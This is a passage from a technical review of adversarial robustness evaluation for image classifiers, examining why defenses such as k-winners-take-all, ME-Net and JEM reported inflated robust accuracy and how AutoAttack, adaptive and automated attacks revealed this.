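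Imbalance could also explain the success of the DLR loss. For a correctly classified image whose top three logits are $z_y$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, let $r = (z_y-z_2)/(z_y-z_3)$, so that the DLR loss is $-r$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\nabla_x z_2-(1-r)\,\nabla_x z_y-r\,\nabla_x z_3}{z_y-z_3}$$

Relative to the runner-up's logit, the correct logit has a weight of 1 in the CW gradient but only $1-r$ in the DLR gradient. For the logits 10, 8 and 5, that weight is 0.6. If the wrong logits are nearly equal, $r$ is close to 1 and the weight is close to zero, so the attack mostly raises the runner-up's logit. In the targeted version, a low-ranked target can reverse the weight's sign, so that the attack raises the correct logit along with the target's. The loss rose steeply in that direction in the adversarial interpolation example.

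Ma and colleagues identify label smoothing as a major cause of imbalance. Label smoothing sets the training target for the correct class below 1 and divides the remainder among the other classes. When the shares are equal, training pushes the wrong logits toward equality, where the DLR loss gives the least weight to the correct logit. Feature scattering uses label smoothing, and both adversarial interpolation and bilateral training alter the labels. Sensible adversarial training is harder to explain this way, because Ma and colleagues describe its distinctive feature as stopping the training attack once the loss passes a threshold.

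The PGD results support this account for most of the group. At a step size of $\varepsilon/4$, robust accuracy was 4.5 to 17 points lower with the DLR loss than with the CW loss on four of the five models. On the fifth, feature scattering, the two accuracies were within 0.6 points, even though that defense uses label smoothing. Something besides imbalance must have contributed to its drop.

Ma and colleagues' method of identifying affected models is also somewhat circular. They designed an attack that spends its early steps on one part of the loss, alternating between the parts from one restart to the next, and then switches to the full loss. They count a model as susceptible if this attack leaves substantially less robust accuracy than PGD does, but an attack with more varied starting directions might do better than PGD for other reasons. The imbalance ratio is a more independent measure,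 although they concede that it cannot predict how far an evaluation overstates robustness. Compared with the best existing single attack, their attack lowered robust accuracy by more than two further points for six of the 17 defenses they tested. In an expanded version of the study, it did so by more than one point for 11 of 24, so the stronger existing attacks had evidently found most of the adversarial examples already.

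### Original attacks that stopped too soon

Some of the large drops occurred because the original evaluations did not run PGD on cross-entropy for long enough. The attack works well on these models when it runs longer.

The clearest case is the 2019 three-network defense by Pang and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues found that the original evaluation used PGD and two similar attacks, each with ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$. These steps can move a pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, so a value that starts at one edge of its allowed range of $\pm\varepsilon$ can get no farther than the middle.

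Tramèr and colleagues took the strongest released version at a budget of 0.01, for which Pang and colleagues had reported 48.4%, and improved the attack in stages:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
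| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

The different attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves toward the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. It was new, so Pang and colleagues could not have used it. But ordinary PGD with better settings had already removed 41 of the 48 points.

Croce and Hein's results at the larger budget of 0.02 show the same pattern. With the original step size of $\varepsilon/10$ but 100 steps and five restarts, PGD on cross-entropy reduced robust accuracy to 0.36%, compared with a reported 30.4%. The same attack reduced the adversarially trained version to 7.27%, compared with a reported 34.0%.

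The original paper contained hints of the problem. Its 30.4% exceeded the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained model at the same budget, and Tramèr and colleagues considered this unlikely for an ensemble without adversarial training. A variant of PGD also tended to beat PGD, although the two differ only in whether they start from the original image or a random point nearby. Using several similar attacks made the evaluation look more thorough than it was, since such attacks tend to fail together.

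*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites this evaluation as an example of an attack that had not converged, along with one by Buckman and colleagues that used only seven steps. It distinguishes this problem from an attack getting stuck in a flat region of the loss. More iterations or a larger step can fix non-convergence, while a flat region calls for a different loss.

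The results suggest that the original attacks on the defenses by Chan et al. and Mustafa et al. were weak. On Chan's defense, PGD on cross-entropy left robust accuracy of about 1.9% with small steps and 9.67% with the oversized step, compared with the reported 15.5%. Small steps worked better, as they normally do, so the original evaluation probably lacked only an ordinary attack with enough iterations. The main reservation is that this model was one of the retrained copies.

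Mustafa's reported robust accuracy of 32.32% seems to have been too high for two reasons. The original attack was weak, since even the least effective version of PGD on cross-entropy left about 17%, roughly half the reported figure. The step size also mattered a great deal. Without momentum, PGD left 17.04% with a step size of $\varepsilon/10$, 13.79% with $\varepsilon/4$ and 4.39% with $2\varepsilon$. Changing to the CW loss did not help, so large logits are an unlikely cause and a misleading loss surface is a more likely one.

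### The largest drop

Croce and Hein give no specific cause for the fall in robust accuracy from 64.25% to zero on the MNIST model by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, but their results suggest that the loss function caused part of it. With cross-entropy and five restarts, all six versions of PGD left robust accuracy between 20.2% and 20.7%, whatever the step size. With the CW or DLR loss, every version reduced it to zero. The models by Atzmon and Pang also showed a large effect from the loss and almost none from the step size, so large logits are a plausible cause here.

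The loss accounts for at most the last 20 points of the drop. The rest may come from a weak original attack, a difference between the original network and the retrained copy, or both. Dividing the copy's logits by 10 or 100 and repeating PGD on cross-entropy would show whether their scale is the cause.

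## Drops in defenses with discontinuous or random outputs

An attack with a different loss, a larger step size or more iterations would have exposed most of the weaknesses described so far. These changes help much less when a model's output jumps as the image changes, or when it varies at random between runs. The gradient computed at one point in one run is then a poor guide to the model's output at nearby points or in the next run.

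### A layer that keeps only its largest outputs

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) changed only one component of a network to make its adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated". Most networks pass each layer's outputs through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Xiao and colleagues instead used k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps the $k$ largest outputs of the layer and sets the others to zero. The number $k$ is a fixed share of the layer's size, usually 10% or 20% in their experiments.

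Suppose a layer has the outputs 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1, and $k=2$. The function keeps 5 and 3.01. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 3.02, the function keeps it instead of 3.01. If a unit in the next layer gives the second output a weight of 2 and the third a weight of −2, their combined contribution jumps from 6.02 to −6.04. With ReLU, which passes on all four outputs, the same change would have moved the contribution only from 0.02 to −0.02.

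The gradient does not reflect this jump. Before the switch, k-WTA sets the third output to zero, so the derivative with respect to it is also zero. The gradient describes the network correctly only while the same units stay active. Keeping a smaller share of the outputs makes the jumps larger, because the values that switch on and off are then farther from zero.

Xiao and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even a small change in the direction of the input almost certainly changes which units are active. The jumps are therefore densely packed around every image. Robustness would require that few of them lead to a wrong class, which the theorem doesn't prove.

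Training still works, partly because the training loss sums over many images, so a jump on any one of them hardly affects the total.

### How the four attacks disagreed

The reported robust accuracy of 52.4% is for a DenseNet-121, a standard network design, with k-WTA at 10% and adversarial training. It is the lowest figure from four white-box attacks of 20 to 40 steps. The same design with ReLU instead of k-WTA had a robust accuracy of 46.3%.

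The table compares Croce and Hein's results for the k-WTA network with those for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The five-restart run comes from Croce and Hein's separate comparison of PGD and APGD.

| Attack | k-WTA network (%) | Mądry and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy, one run | 39.99 | 44.75 |
| APGD on cross-entropy, five restarts | 32.38 | 44.56 |
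| APGD on targeted DLR | 32.34 | 44.28 |
| Targeted FAB | 79.28 | 44.75 |
| Square Attack | 20.44 | 53.10 |
| AutoAttack | 18.50 | 44.04 |
| Reported | 52.4 | 47.04 |

Restarting the cross-entropy attack lowered robust accuracy by 7.6 points on the k-WTA network and by 0.2 points on the other. This is consistent with the attack succeeding on the k-WTA network partly by luck, since more attempts would then produce more successes. The choice of loss made little difference, as untargeted APGD with five restarts left robust accuracy between 31% and 33% with the cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses.

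FAB did not break any images. It estimates the boundary between two classes from the slope of the logits. On this network, that slope is valid only until the next jump in the logits, so the estimated boundary is probably far from any real one.

Square Attack was by far the most effective attack, and running it longer lowered accuracy further. The longer run mentioned earlier left only 8.0% on 500 images. The margin of error for that many images is about 2.4 points, so the choice of images can't explain the difference from 20.44%.

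The re-evaluation may have attacked a different network from the one that scored 52.4% in the paper. The paper's network classified 81.6% of untouched images correctly, which differs from the attacked network's accuracy by 2.3 points. That difference is unlikely to explain much of the 33.9-point drop in accuracy under attack.

Xiao and colleagues had also tried black-box attacks, but only transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute network and then tries them on the target. Tramèr and colleagues point out that these attacks often fail even when the substitute has the same design as the target, because two networks trained from different starting weights can differ greatly internally. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also describes the transfer test as weak, and notes that Tramèr and colleagues suspected an attack that queries the network might work well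 but did not try one. Square Attack does query the network, and its result supports their suspicion.

### The adaptive attack on k-WTA

Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD, raising the number of steps from 40 to 400. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then moved away from an image in a random direction and plotted the gap between the correct logit and its closest rival. The gap stayed almost constant, jumped, and stayed almost constant again within changes of at most 0.1% of the pixel range.

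They concluded that the attack needed a direction that holds over a wider area than one of these small plateaus. One can get such a direction by averaging the loss over many random points near the image. If $\delta$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged loss is

$$\bar L(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[L(x+\delta)\big]$$

This function is smooth even where $L$ itself jumps, for much the same reason that training on many images works. For normally distributed noise, its gradient is

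$$\nabla \bar L(x) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\delta\,\big(L(x+\delta)-L(x-\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The attacker draws a random $\delta$ and compares the loss on the image plus $\delta$ with the loss on the image minus $\delta$. If the first is higher, the estimate moves toward $\delta$, and otherwise away from it. After enough draws, the random parts cancel and a useful direction remains. The method uses only values of the loss, so the network's misleading gradients don't affect it.

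Tramèr and colleagues describe their attack as an estimate of this kind, known as finite differences, but the formula in their appendix averages the network's gradients instead. The two methods can give very different answers on a function with jumps. If a loss is 0 to the left of some point and 1 to the right, its gradient is zero at practically every sample, so the average is also zero, but comparing loss values shows that the loss is higher on the right. The formula is probably a slip, because finite differences fit both their description of the attack and their diagnosis of the problem. Their released code would show which method they ran.

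The attack used 20,000 perturbations per step, with a standard deviation of 8/255, for 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image. That is 400 times as many as Square Attack makes in AutoAttack. The attack was tested on two k-WTA networks of another standard design, ResNet-18, at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell from a reported 13.1% to 0% on the network with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% on the adversarially trained one.

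In the original tests by Xiao and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with ReLU kept 43.6% accuracy under attack. Stronger attacks usually lower such a network's accuracy by only a few points, so k-WTA seems to have removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training provides. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the jumps in k-WTA's output can create adversarial examples, even around images that the network would otherwise classify correctly with high confidence. The weak training attack, PGD with eight steps, probably contributed too.

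The 0.16% figure does not strictly apply to the DenseNet-121 that AutoAttack reduced to 18.50% robust accuracy, because it comes from a different network. But both networks use the same activation function and kind of training, and Square Attack had already reduced the DenseNet-121 to 8.0%, so its true robust accuracy is probably close to zero.

### Measuring an attack on a random model

A classifier with a random component may classify the same altered image correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Croce and Hein therefore classified each finished adversarial image five times and averaged the accuracy. Counting an image as broken after a single mistake would have greatly overstated the attack's success. If a model misclassifies an image in 5% of runs and the evaluator checks it 100 times during an attack, the chance of seeing at least one mistake is above 99%.

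Randomness also makes the attack itself harder, because the gradient from one run is partly noise. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which researchers first developed for images that undergo a random transformation before they reach the classifier. Write $L_r$ for the loss when the model's random choices are $r$. Before each step, the attacker computes the gradient several times with fresh random choices and takes the mean, here over 20 computations:

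$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_r\big[L_r(x,y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\nabla_x L_{r_i}(x,y)$$

Averaging gradients is legitimate here, unlike on a function with jumps, provided the model is smooth for any fixed random choices.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ threat model, the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the true average derivative for one pixel value is 1 and the noise in a single run is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. One run gives the correct sign about 60% of the time, and the mean of 20 runs does so about 87% of the time.

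Croce and Hein also modified Square Attack so that it keeps a new square only if it improves the average loss over 20 runs. Otherwise, the search could keep a useless square after one lucky result. Because the repeated runs take longer, they limited the attack to 1,000 iterations.

The re-evaluation left FAB out of the ensemble for the randomized defenses. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, so it returns images on or just past the boundary between two classes. If the boundary shifts a little with every run, such an image will often end up back on the correct side.

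### Results for EnResNet, ME-Net and JEM

All nine rows concern CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ threat models. The drop is in percentage points, and the other figures are percentages. Croce and Hein give no Square Attack result for ME-Net.

| Model | Budget | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Reported | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnResNet | 8/255 | 48.81 | 49.37 | 78.61 | 45.56 | 51.48 | 5.9 |
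| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 30.1 | 31.9 | – | 26.3 | 52.8 | 26.5 |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 21.5 | 24.3 | – | 18.2 | 40.8 | 22.6 |
| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 11.69 | 15.88 | 79.32 | 9.92 | 47.6 | 37.7 |
| JEM-1 | 8/255 | 9.15 | 13.85 | 79.25 | 8.15 | 41.8 | 33.6 |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 7.19 | 12.63 | 73.12 | 6.36 | 19.8 | 13.4 |
| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 49.10 | 52.55 | 89.32 | 47.97 | 72.6 | 24.6 |
| JEM-1 | 4/255 | 46.08 | 49.71 | 90.17 | 45.49 | 67.1 | 21.6 |
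| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 42.98 | 47.74 | 89.52 | 42.55 | 50.8 | 8.2 |

Seven of the nine rows show a drop of more than ten points, compared with 13 of the 49 deterministic models. The rows come from only three papers, so this is weak evidence about random defenses in general.

EnResNet lost the least. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies*, built it from residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. They add random noise after every block,

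$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l) + \text{noise}$$

and average the outputs of several such networks trained together, five in the version that Croce and Hein attacked. The design comes from an analogy with physics. Wang and colleagues treat the network as an equation that carries values along a flow, and the noise as diffusion that smooths the result. They prove that a small change in the input has a limited effect on the solution of the smoothed equation. The network only approximates that equation, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the network's robustness. EnResNet also uses adversarial training, which may be why most of its reported accuracy survived.

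JEM, by Grathwohl and colleagues, is both a classifier and a generative model of images. Each version is named for the number of random refinement steps it applies to an image before classifying it. Going from zero steps to ten raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by 27.8 points in the reported figures, but by only 3.6 points under AutoAttack.

The true benefit may be even smaller. Croce and Hein found that randomness had little effect on JEM, so they attacked only JEM-0, using ordinary unaveraged gradients, and reused the resulting images on JEM-1 and JEM-10. Such transfer attacks can be strong when the models are nearly identical, as these are, but an attack made for JEM-10 itself might well reduce its accuracy below 9.92%.

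The JEM results also show that FAB's adversarial images are fragile. At 8/255, all three versions had between 62% and 67% accuracy under FAB, even though their accuracy on unmodified images varies by less than a tenth of a point between runs.

One detail of the method could make AutoAttack's accuracy figures slightly too low. For each image, Croce and Hein chose the attack whose result the model misclassified most often in five runs. If they then scored the chosen images on those same runs, lucky results would count in the attack's favor. They do not make clear whether they used new runs. Going from the best single attack to the ensemble lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 3.8 points on EnResNet and ME-Net, and by less than 2 points on JEM, whose outputs vary less. Luck may have contributed to this pattern, but attacks that succeed on different images could also produce it. The choice cannot explain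 the large drops, because the two ME-Net models still lost 22.7 and 19.3 points with cross-entropy alone.

### Why cross-entropy beat the DLR loss

APGD did better with cross-entropy than with the DLR loss in all nine rows, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. Croce and Hein explain that maximizing cross-entropy lowers the model's confidence in the correct class. This helps against a random model because an image that the model barely misclassifies may be classified correctly in the next run.

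For example, if the highest-scoring wrong class, the correct class and a third class have logits of 1, 0.5 and 0, the model misclassifies the image, but noise that shifts the logits by 1 could easily reverse the order of the top two. With logits of 10, 5 and 0, the same noise would not change the order. The DLR loss is 0.5 in both cases because it ignores scale, which protects it against very large logits but is a disadvantage here. Cross-entropy rises from about 1.2 to 5.0, so maximizing it favors the second image, whose misclassification is more likely to survive the noise.

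However, noise can't be the full explanation, because the DLR loss did worst relative to cross-entropy on JEM-0 at 8/255, where the randomness is slight. These runs also used the untargeted DLR loss, which is weaker than the targeted version on most deterministic models.

### A standard and an adaptive attack on ME-Net

ME-Net randomly deletes some of an image's pixels, estimates the missing values from the remaining ones and classifies the reconstructed image. Yang and colleagues, who proposed it, attacked it with PGD. Because they could not differentiate through the reconstruction, they computed gradients as if it left the image unchanged. They restarted the attack several times but did not average over the random deletions at each step.

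Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the original kind of attack, which left robust accuracy at 35% on the ordinary version and 50% on the adversarially trained one. They then averaged each gradient over 40 random deletions, which lowered these figures to 15% and 32%. Failing to account for the randomness had therefore inflated robust accuracy by about 20 points in each case, most of the gap between the reported figures and AutoAttack's.

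| Version of ME-Net | Reported (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Tramèr and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.8 | 18.2 | 15 |
| Adversarial training | 52.8 | 26.3 | 32 |

The adaptive attack did slightly better on one version, and AutoAttack did clearly better on the other. Both groups got their models from the inventors, but they may have attacked different networks, and ME-Net has several reconstruction methods. If the networks were the same, the lower figure in each row would be the better estimate. A hand-designed attack is not necessarily stronger, even when its designers understand the defense well.

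Unlike k-WTA, ME-Net seems to have some real robustness. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the random deletion and reconstruction and attacked the ordinarily trained classifier alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on incomplete images had apparently helped a little. Adding the defense to adversarial training was still worse than using adversarial training alone, which keeps accuracy above 40% with the same design.

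### Reading a table in which the attacks disagree

When attacks give widely different estimates of a model's robust accuracy, even the lowest is probably too high. The three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack gave results within half a percentage point of each other on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but 47 points apart on the k-WTA network. Each attack missed many adversarial examples that another found, so there was little reason to think that AutoAttack's four attacks together had found them all, and a longer run of Square Attack did find more.

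In the original paper, Xiao and colleagues ran four white-box attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Accuracy under attack ranged from 43.6% to 46.8% with ReLU and from 50.7% to 70.4% with k-WTA at 10%. They read the higher figures as greater robustness, but the much wider spread already suggested that the attacks had stopped working properly.

A wide spread between attacks is less worrying if it has a known cause that affects only one of them. On the CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, very large logits hampered only the cross-entropy attack, while targeted DLR and FAB both found robust accuracy of about 41%, within half a point of each other. It is also normal for Square Attack to trail the gradient-based attacks by several points on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. When Square Attack leads on such a network, as it did with k-WTA, AutoAttack's figure is probably a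 loose upper bound on robust accuracy.

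## Why surviving the ensemble does not confirm robustness

When AutoAttack succeeds on an image, it produces an altered image that anyone can check by measuring its distance from the original and running the classifier on it. If the change is within the budget and the classifier's answer is wrong, a deterministic model is not robust at that image, regardless of how the attacker found the change.

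When AutoAttack fails on an image, we know only that 19 gradient-based runs and 5,000 random-search queries found no adversarial example. The allowed changes to a CIFAR-10 image form a cube in 3,072 dimensions, which has $2^{3072}$ corners, or more than $10^{924}$. No attack can try more than a tiny fraction of them. A failed search is good evidence of robustness only if the search would probably have found an adversarial example had one existed. That probability seems high for an ordinary adversarially trained network, but it is unknown for a new kind of defense, because the defense may have changed the properties of the network that the attack relies on.

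Uesato and colleagues call the gap between a model's measured and true robustness its obscurity to the attack. They define it in terms of risk, but in the notation used here it is

$$\text{obscurity to } A = R_A - R^{*}$$

If the reported accuracy and AutoAttack's figure refer to the same network and images, the original attack overstated the model's robust accuracy by at least the difference between them. How much AutoAttack overstates it remains unknown. A drop of three points could therefore mean that the original attack was nearly right, or that both attacks missed the same adversarial examples.

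### When a proof limits the error

A proven lower bound on robust accuracy holds against every possible attack within the perturbation budget, so it limits how much any one attack can have missed. For the provably robust MNIST model by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the certified accuracy is 93.32% and AutoAttack's figure is 93.96%. Out of 10,000 test images, the attack broke 604 (counting the 162 that the model misclassified without any attack), and the proof covers 9,332. The remaining 64 images are undecided, so AutoAttack overestimated the model's robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points.

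Measured against the same range, the reported accuracy of 96.38% was 2.42 to 3.06 points too high. The FAB attack alone left accuracy at 96.84%, so it missed adversarial examples for at least 288 images.

No such range was available for the main CIFAR-10 results. Croce and Hein note that provable defenses could not yet compete with adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 when large perturbations were allowed. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack's 44.04% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, with no useful proven lower bound. The best reason to think the figure is nearly right is that years of public attempts, by people free to design any attack they liked, lowered it only to 44.03%. Failed searches are stronger evidence when they are varied and the people running them want to succeed, but they don't prove that no better attack exists.

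### The case against automated attacks

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool, however sophisticated, can evaluate defenses comprehensively. They base this on an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem", that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops that attack without being robust.

When reviewers cited AutoAttack as a counterexample to their paper's argument, Tramèr and colleagues replied that its results supported the argument, because it had failed to break defenses that they broke completely. Of the four defenses in both studies, they count two on which AutoAttack only partly succeeded. The k-winners-take-all network is a convincing example. The other appears to be ME-Net, which is much less convincing because AutoAttack did better on one of its two versions and the hand-designed attack did better on the other. On the remaining two defenses, both by Pang and colleagues,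 AutoAttack did about as well as the hand-designed attacks.

A stronger objection is that AutoAttack doesn't fit some defenses. Five of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied try to detect adversarial examples, so an attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector, and a loss that captures both aims is hard to choose. A detector by Roth and colleagues, for example, adds random noise to an image and checks how much the logits change. Common attacks produce images whose logits are either much more or much less sensitive to noise than those of ordinary images, and the detector catches both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of an unmodified image from another class. This reduced accuracy to 17% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and averaging over the noise reduced it to zero. An attack that optimizes only for misclassification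 isn't designed to produce such images.

AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to speech recognition, which one of the five detectors protects. It doesn't cover attackers who are allowed to change only a few pixels, but by any amount, which is the threat that another of the thirteen defenses addresses.

Tramèr and colleagues also described to reviewers a way to beat the ensemble. If FAB and Square Attack already fail on a defense, its designer can add a component that hides the gradients from PGD, such as a layer that rounds its inputs. The modified defense then passes, although an attacker who knows about the layer can easily get around it.

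Croce and Hein's results suggest how much a rounding layer could inflate AutoAttack's estimate of robustness. On the model by Chan and colleagues, APGD on the targeted DLR loss left 0.53% robust accuracy, while Square Attack left 71.43%. A rounding layer has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so adding one would stall FAB and both versions of APGD, which all need gradients. AutoAttack would then depend on Square Attack and might report about 71% robust accuracy for a model with almost no robustness. An attacker could recover the lost gradients by computing them as if the rounding layer were absent.

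### What the minimal test does cover

This does not contradict Croce and Hein, who offered AutoAttack only as a minimal test and recommended it as one part of a standard evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues called it a strong baseline. The remaining dispute is over how much anyone can infer when a defense survives AutoAttack.

Croce and colleagues address this problem in part on their RobustBench leaderboard by flagging entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. At first, they flagged only the k-winners-take-all model. A separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy found by any known evaluation, so a successful adaptive attack can correct an overestimate.

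Tramèr and colleagues also pointed out that most of the models in the AutoAttack study used adversarial training. Such a model classifies images in the ordinary way, with no detector, random step or unusual layer, so an attack usually doesn't need to be adapted to it. This explains why a fixed attack could do so well across the sample. But AutoAttack's success on those models is little evidence of how well it works on defenses that change how the network processes an image.

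### An automated search for adaptive attacks

Yao and colleagues tested how much a fixed ensemble misses by automating part of an expert's work. In 2021, Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, broke existing adaptive attacks down into reusable parts and wrote a program that searches for the best combination for a given model. The search has three stages:

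1. The program tries removing layers from the network or replacing their gradients with approximations, and keeps the version that is easiest to attack. It uses this version only to generate adversarial images, which it then tests on the original model.
2. It tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one combination is left.
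3. It sets aside the images that this attack breaks and searches for another attack on the rest, usually until it has three.

On ten of the 24 models tested, the search lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 51 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results.

| Model | AutoAttack (%) | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues, with a detector | 77.64 | 26.87 |
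| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained, at 4/255 | 64.91 | 17.70 |
| Adversarially trained model with random rotation added | 49.53 | 41.99 |
| Guo and colleagues, input transformations, at 4/255 | 22.30 | 12.14 |
| JEM with two gradient-hiding components added | 15.27 | 5.24 |
| Gowal and colleagues, adversarially trained | 62.80 | 62.79 |
| Carmon and colleagues, adversarially trained | 59.53 | 59.51 |

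The two largest gains needed extra computation. With the usual time limit, the search lowered the k-winners-take-all model's accuracy by only 1.35 points. Lowering it by 47 points took 2,280 minutes, compared with 157 for AutoAttack. On the model with a detector, the usual three attacks reduced accuracy to 39.54%, and reaching 26.87% took eight. But Stutz and colleagues had already reduced that model's accuracy to 31.6% with their own attacks. Using AutoAttack instead would have more than doubled the model's apparent robustness.

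The JEM result is a real example of the recipe by Tramèr and colleagues. Without the added components, the model had 5.15% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding JPEG compression and a layer that distorts the output scores raised that figure to 15.27%, even though Yao and colleagues gave AutoAttack approximate gradients for the components it could not differentiate. The search removed the distorting layer and brought the figure back down to 5.24%, so the components had added about ten points of apparent robustness but almost no real robustness.

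On five adversarially trained models from the top of RobustBench, the results of AutoAttack and the attack search never differed by more than 0.08 points. This is good evidence that AutoAttack is adequate for such models. However, every attack the search found for them was a variation of APGD, which AutoAttack also uses, so both methods could miss the same adversarial examples.

The automated search by Yao and colleagues can miss stronger attacks. When they withheld the gradient-estimation method known to break k-winners-take-all, the search left the model with 2.31% robust accuracy, while the known method reduces it to 0.16%. On a detector by Hu and colleagues, the search left 3.07% robust accuracy, though a hand-designed attack had reduced it to zero. Yao and colleagues expect experts to keep designing new kinds of attack. Their tool weakens the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated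 at all, but its failure to break a defense does not show that the defense is robust.

### Ninety percent accuracy from gradient masking

The most extreme gap comes from models that nobody proposed as a defense. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. They adversarially trained only the denoiser, with a very low learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The denoiser barely changed the images, and the classifier kept its accuracy on unattacked ones. But the gradients became nearly useless to an attacker, even though the whole model was differentiable and contained nothing known to cause this problem.

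In their strongest example, they attacked a classifier that had already been adversarially trained at a budget of 2/255, using a budget of 8/255 on 500 CIFAR-10 images. They also tested a random ensemble, which picks one of three such models each time it receives an image. The table shows the accuracy left as they added attacks, followed by the result of an adaptive attack.

| Attack | Single model (%) | Random ensemble (%) |
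|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 94.4 |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| + APGD on a DLR loss | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| + targeted FAB | 92.4 | not run |
| + Square Attack | 41.0 | 90.8 |
| Adaptive attack | 15.2 | 18.2 |

Because the denoiser leaves images almost unchanged, an adaptive attack can simply run APGD on the classifier alone and feed the resulting images to the full model.

Square Attack exposed most of the problem on the single model, as Croce and Hein intended when they included it. Switching randomly among three models then disabled Square Attack too, probably because an apparent improvement during its search could now come from a change of model. Randomness alone was not enough to defeat AutoAttack. When Boytsov and colleagues built random ensembles from three different network designs without denoisers, accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly below the separate models' average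 under PGD. Reaching 90.8% required both the denoiser, which stopped the gradient-based attacks, and random switching, which stopped Square Attack.

A careful user might have avoided part of this error. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, and the AutoAttack software prints a warning when it detects one, though Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss. The warning recommends the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, but that version contains only gradient-based attacks. Boytsov and colleagues had added Square Attack to it themselves, so the recommended version alone would have left accuracy at 92.4%.

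### A defense that passed and then failed

Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran AutoAttack on their own defense, *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, and claimed high robust accuracy without adversarial training, at 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The defense classifies several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, using the internal features of several layers as well as the final one. They also had evidence that its gradients were useful. An unrestricted attack that started from a blank image and targeted the label "cat" produced cat-like features, as it often does on robust models.

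Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with the released code and attacked it at 8/255. Croce and Hein were among the seven authors. Much of the difficulty of attacking the defense came from its rule for combining the layers' scores. The rule subtracts the highest score in each layer, then the highest remaining score for each class, and returns the third-highest result for each class. Zhang and colleagues replaced this rule with a plain average to search for adversarial images, then tested those images on the full defense.

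| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + plain average during the search | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + gradients averaged over the random choices | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

These figures come from only 100 images per dataset, so the margin of error is about 6 points for the lowest CIFAR-10 figure and 10 points for AutoAttack's. The 51-point gap is far larger than either margin.

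The adapted APGD alone reached 13.8% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack uses the same algorithm, so the algorithm was not the main weakness. A person had to notice that the combining rule was hindering the attack, remove it, and set the amount of averaging to suit the defense. Zhang and colleagues conclude that running a standard tool such as AutoAttack "is not sufficient".

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack worked in several stages and mistakenly measured the change in each stage from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change could be ten times the allowed budget. Fort, who invented the defense, found the error, and the corrected attack reduced the defense's accuracy to 11% and 14%. Because the attack produced counterexamples, Fort could settle the matter by measuring the altered images. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check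 them with a separate program.

### Diffusion models as a defense

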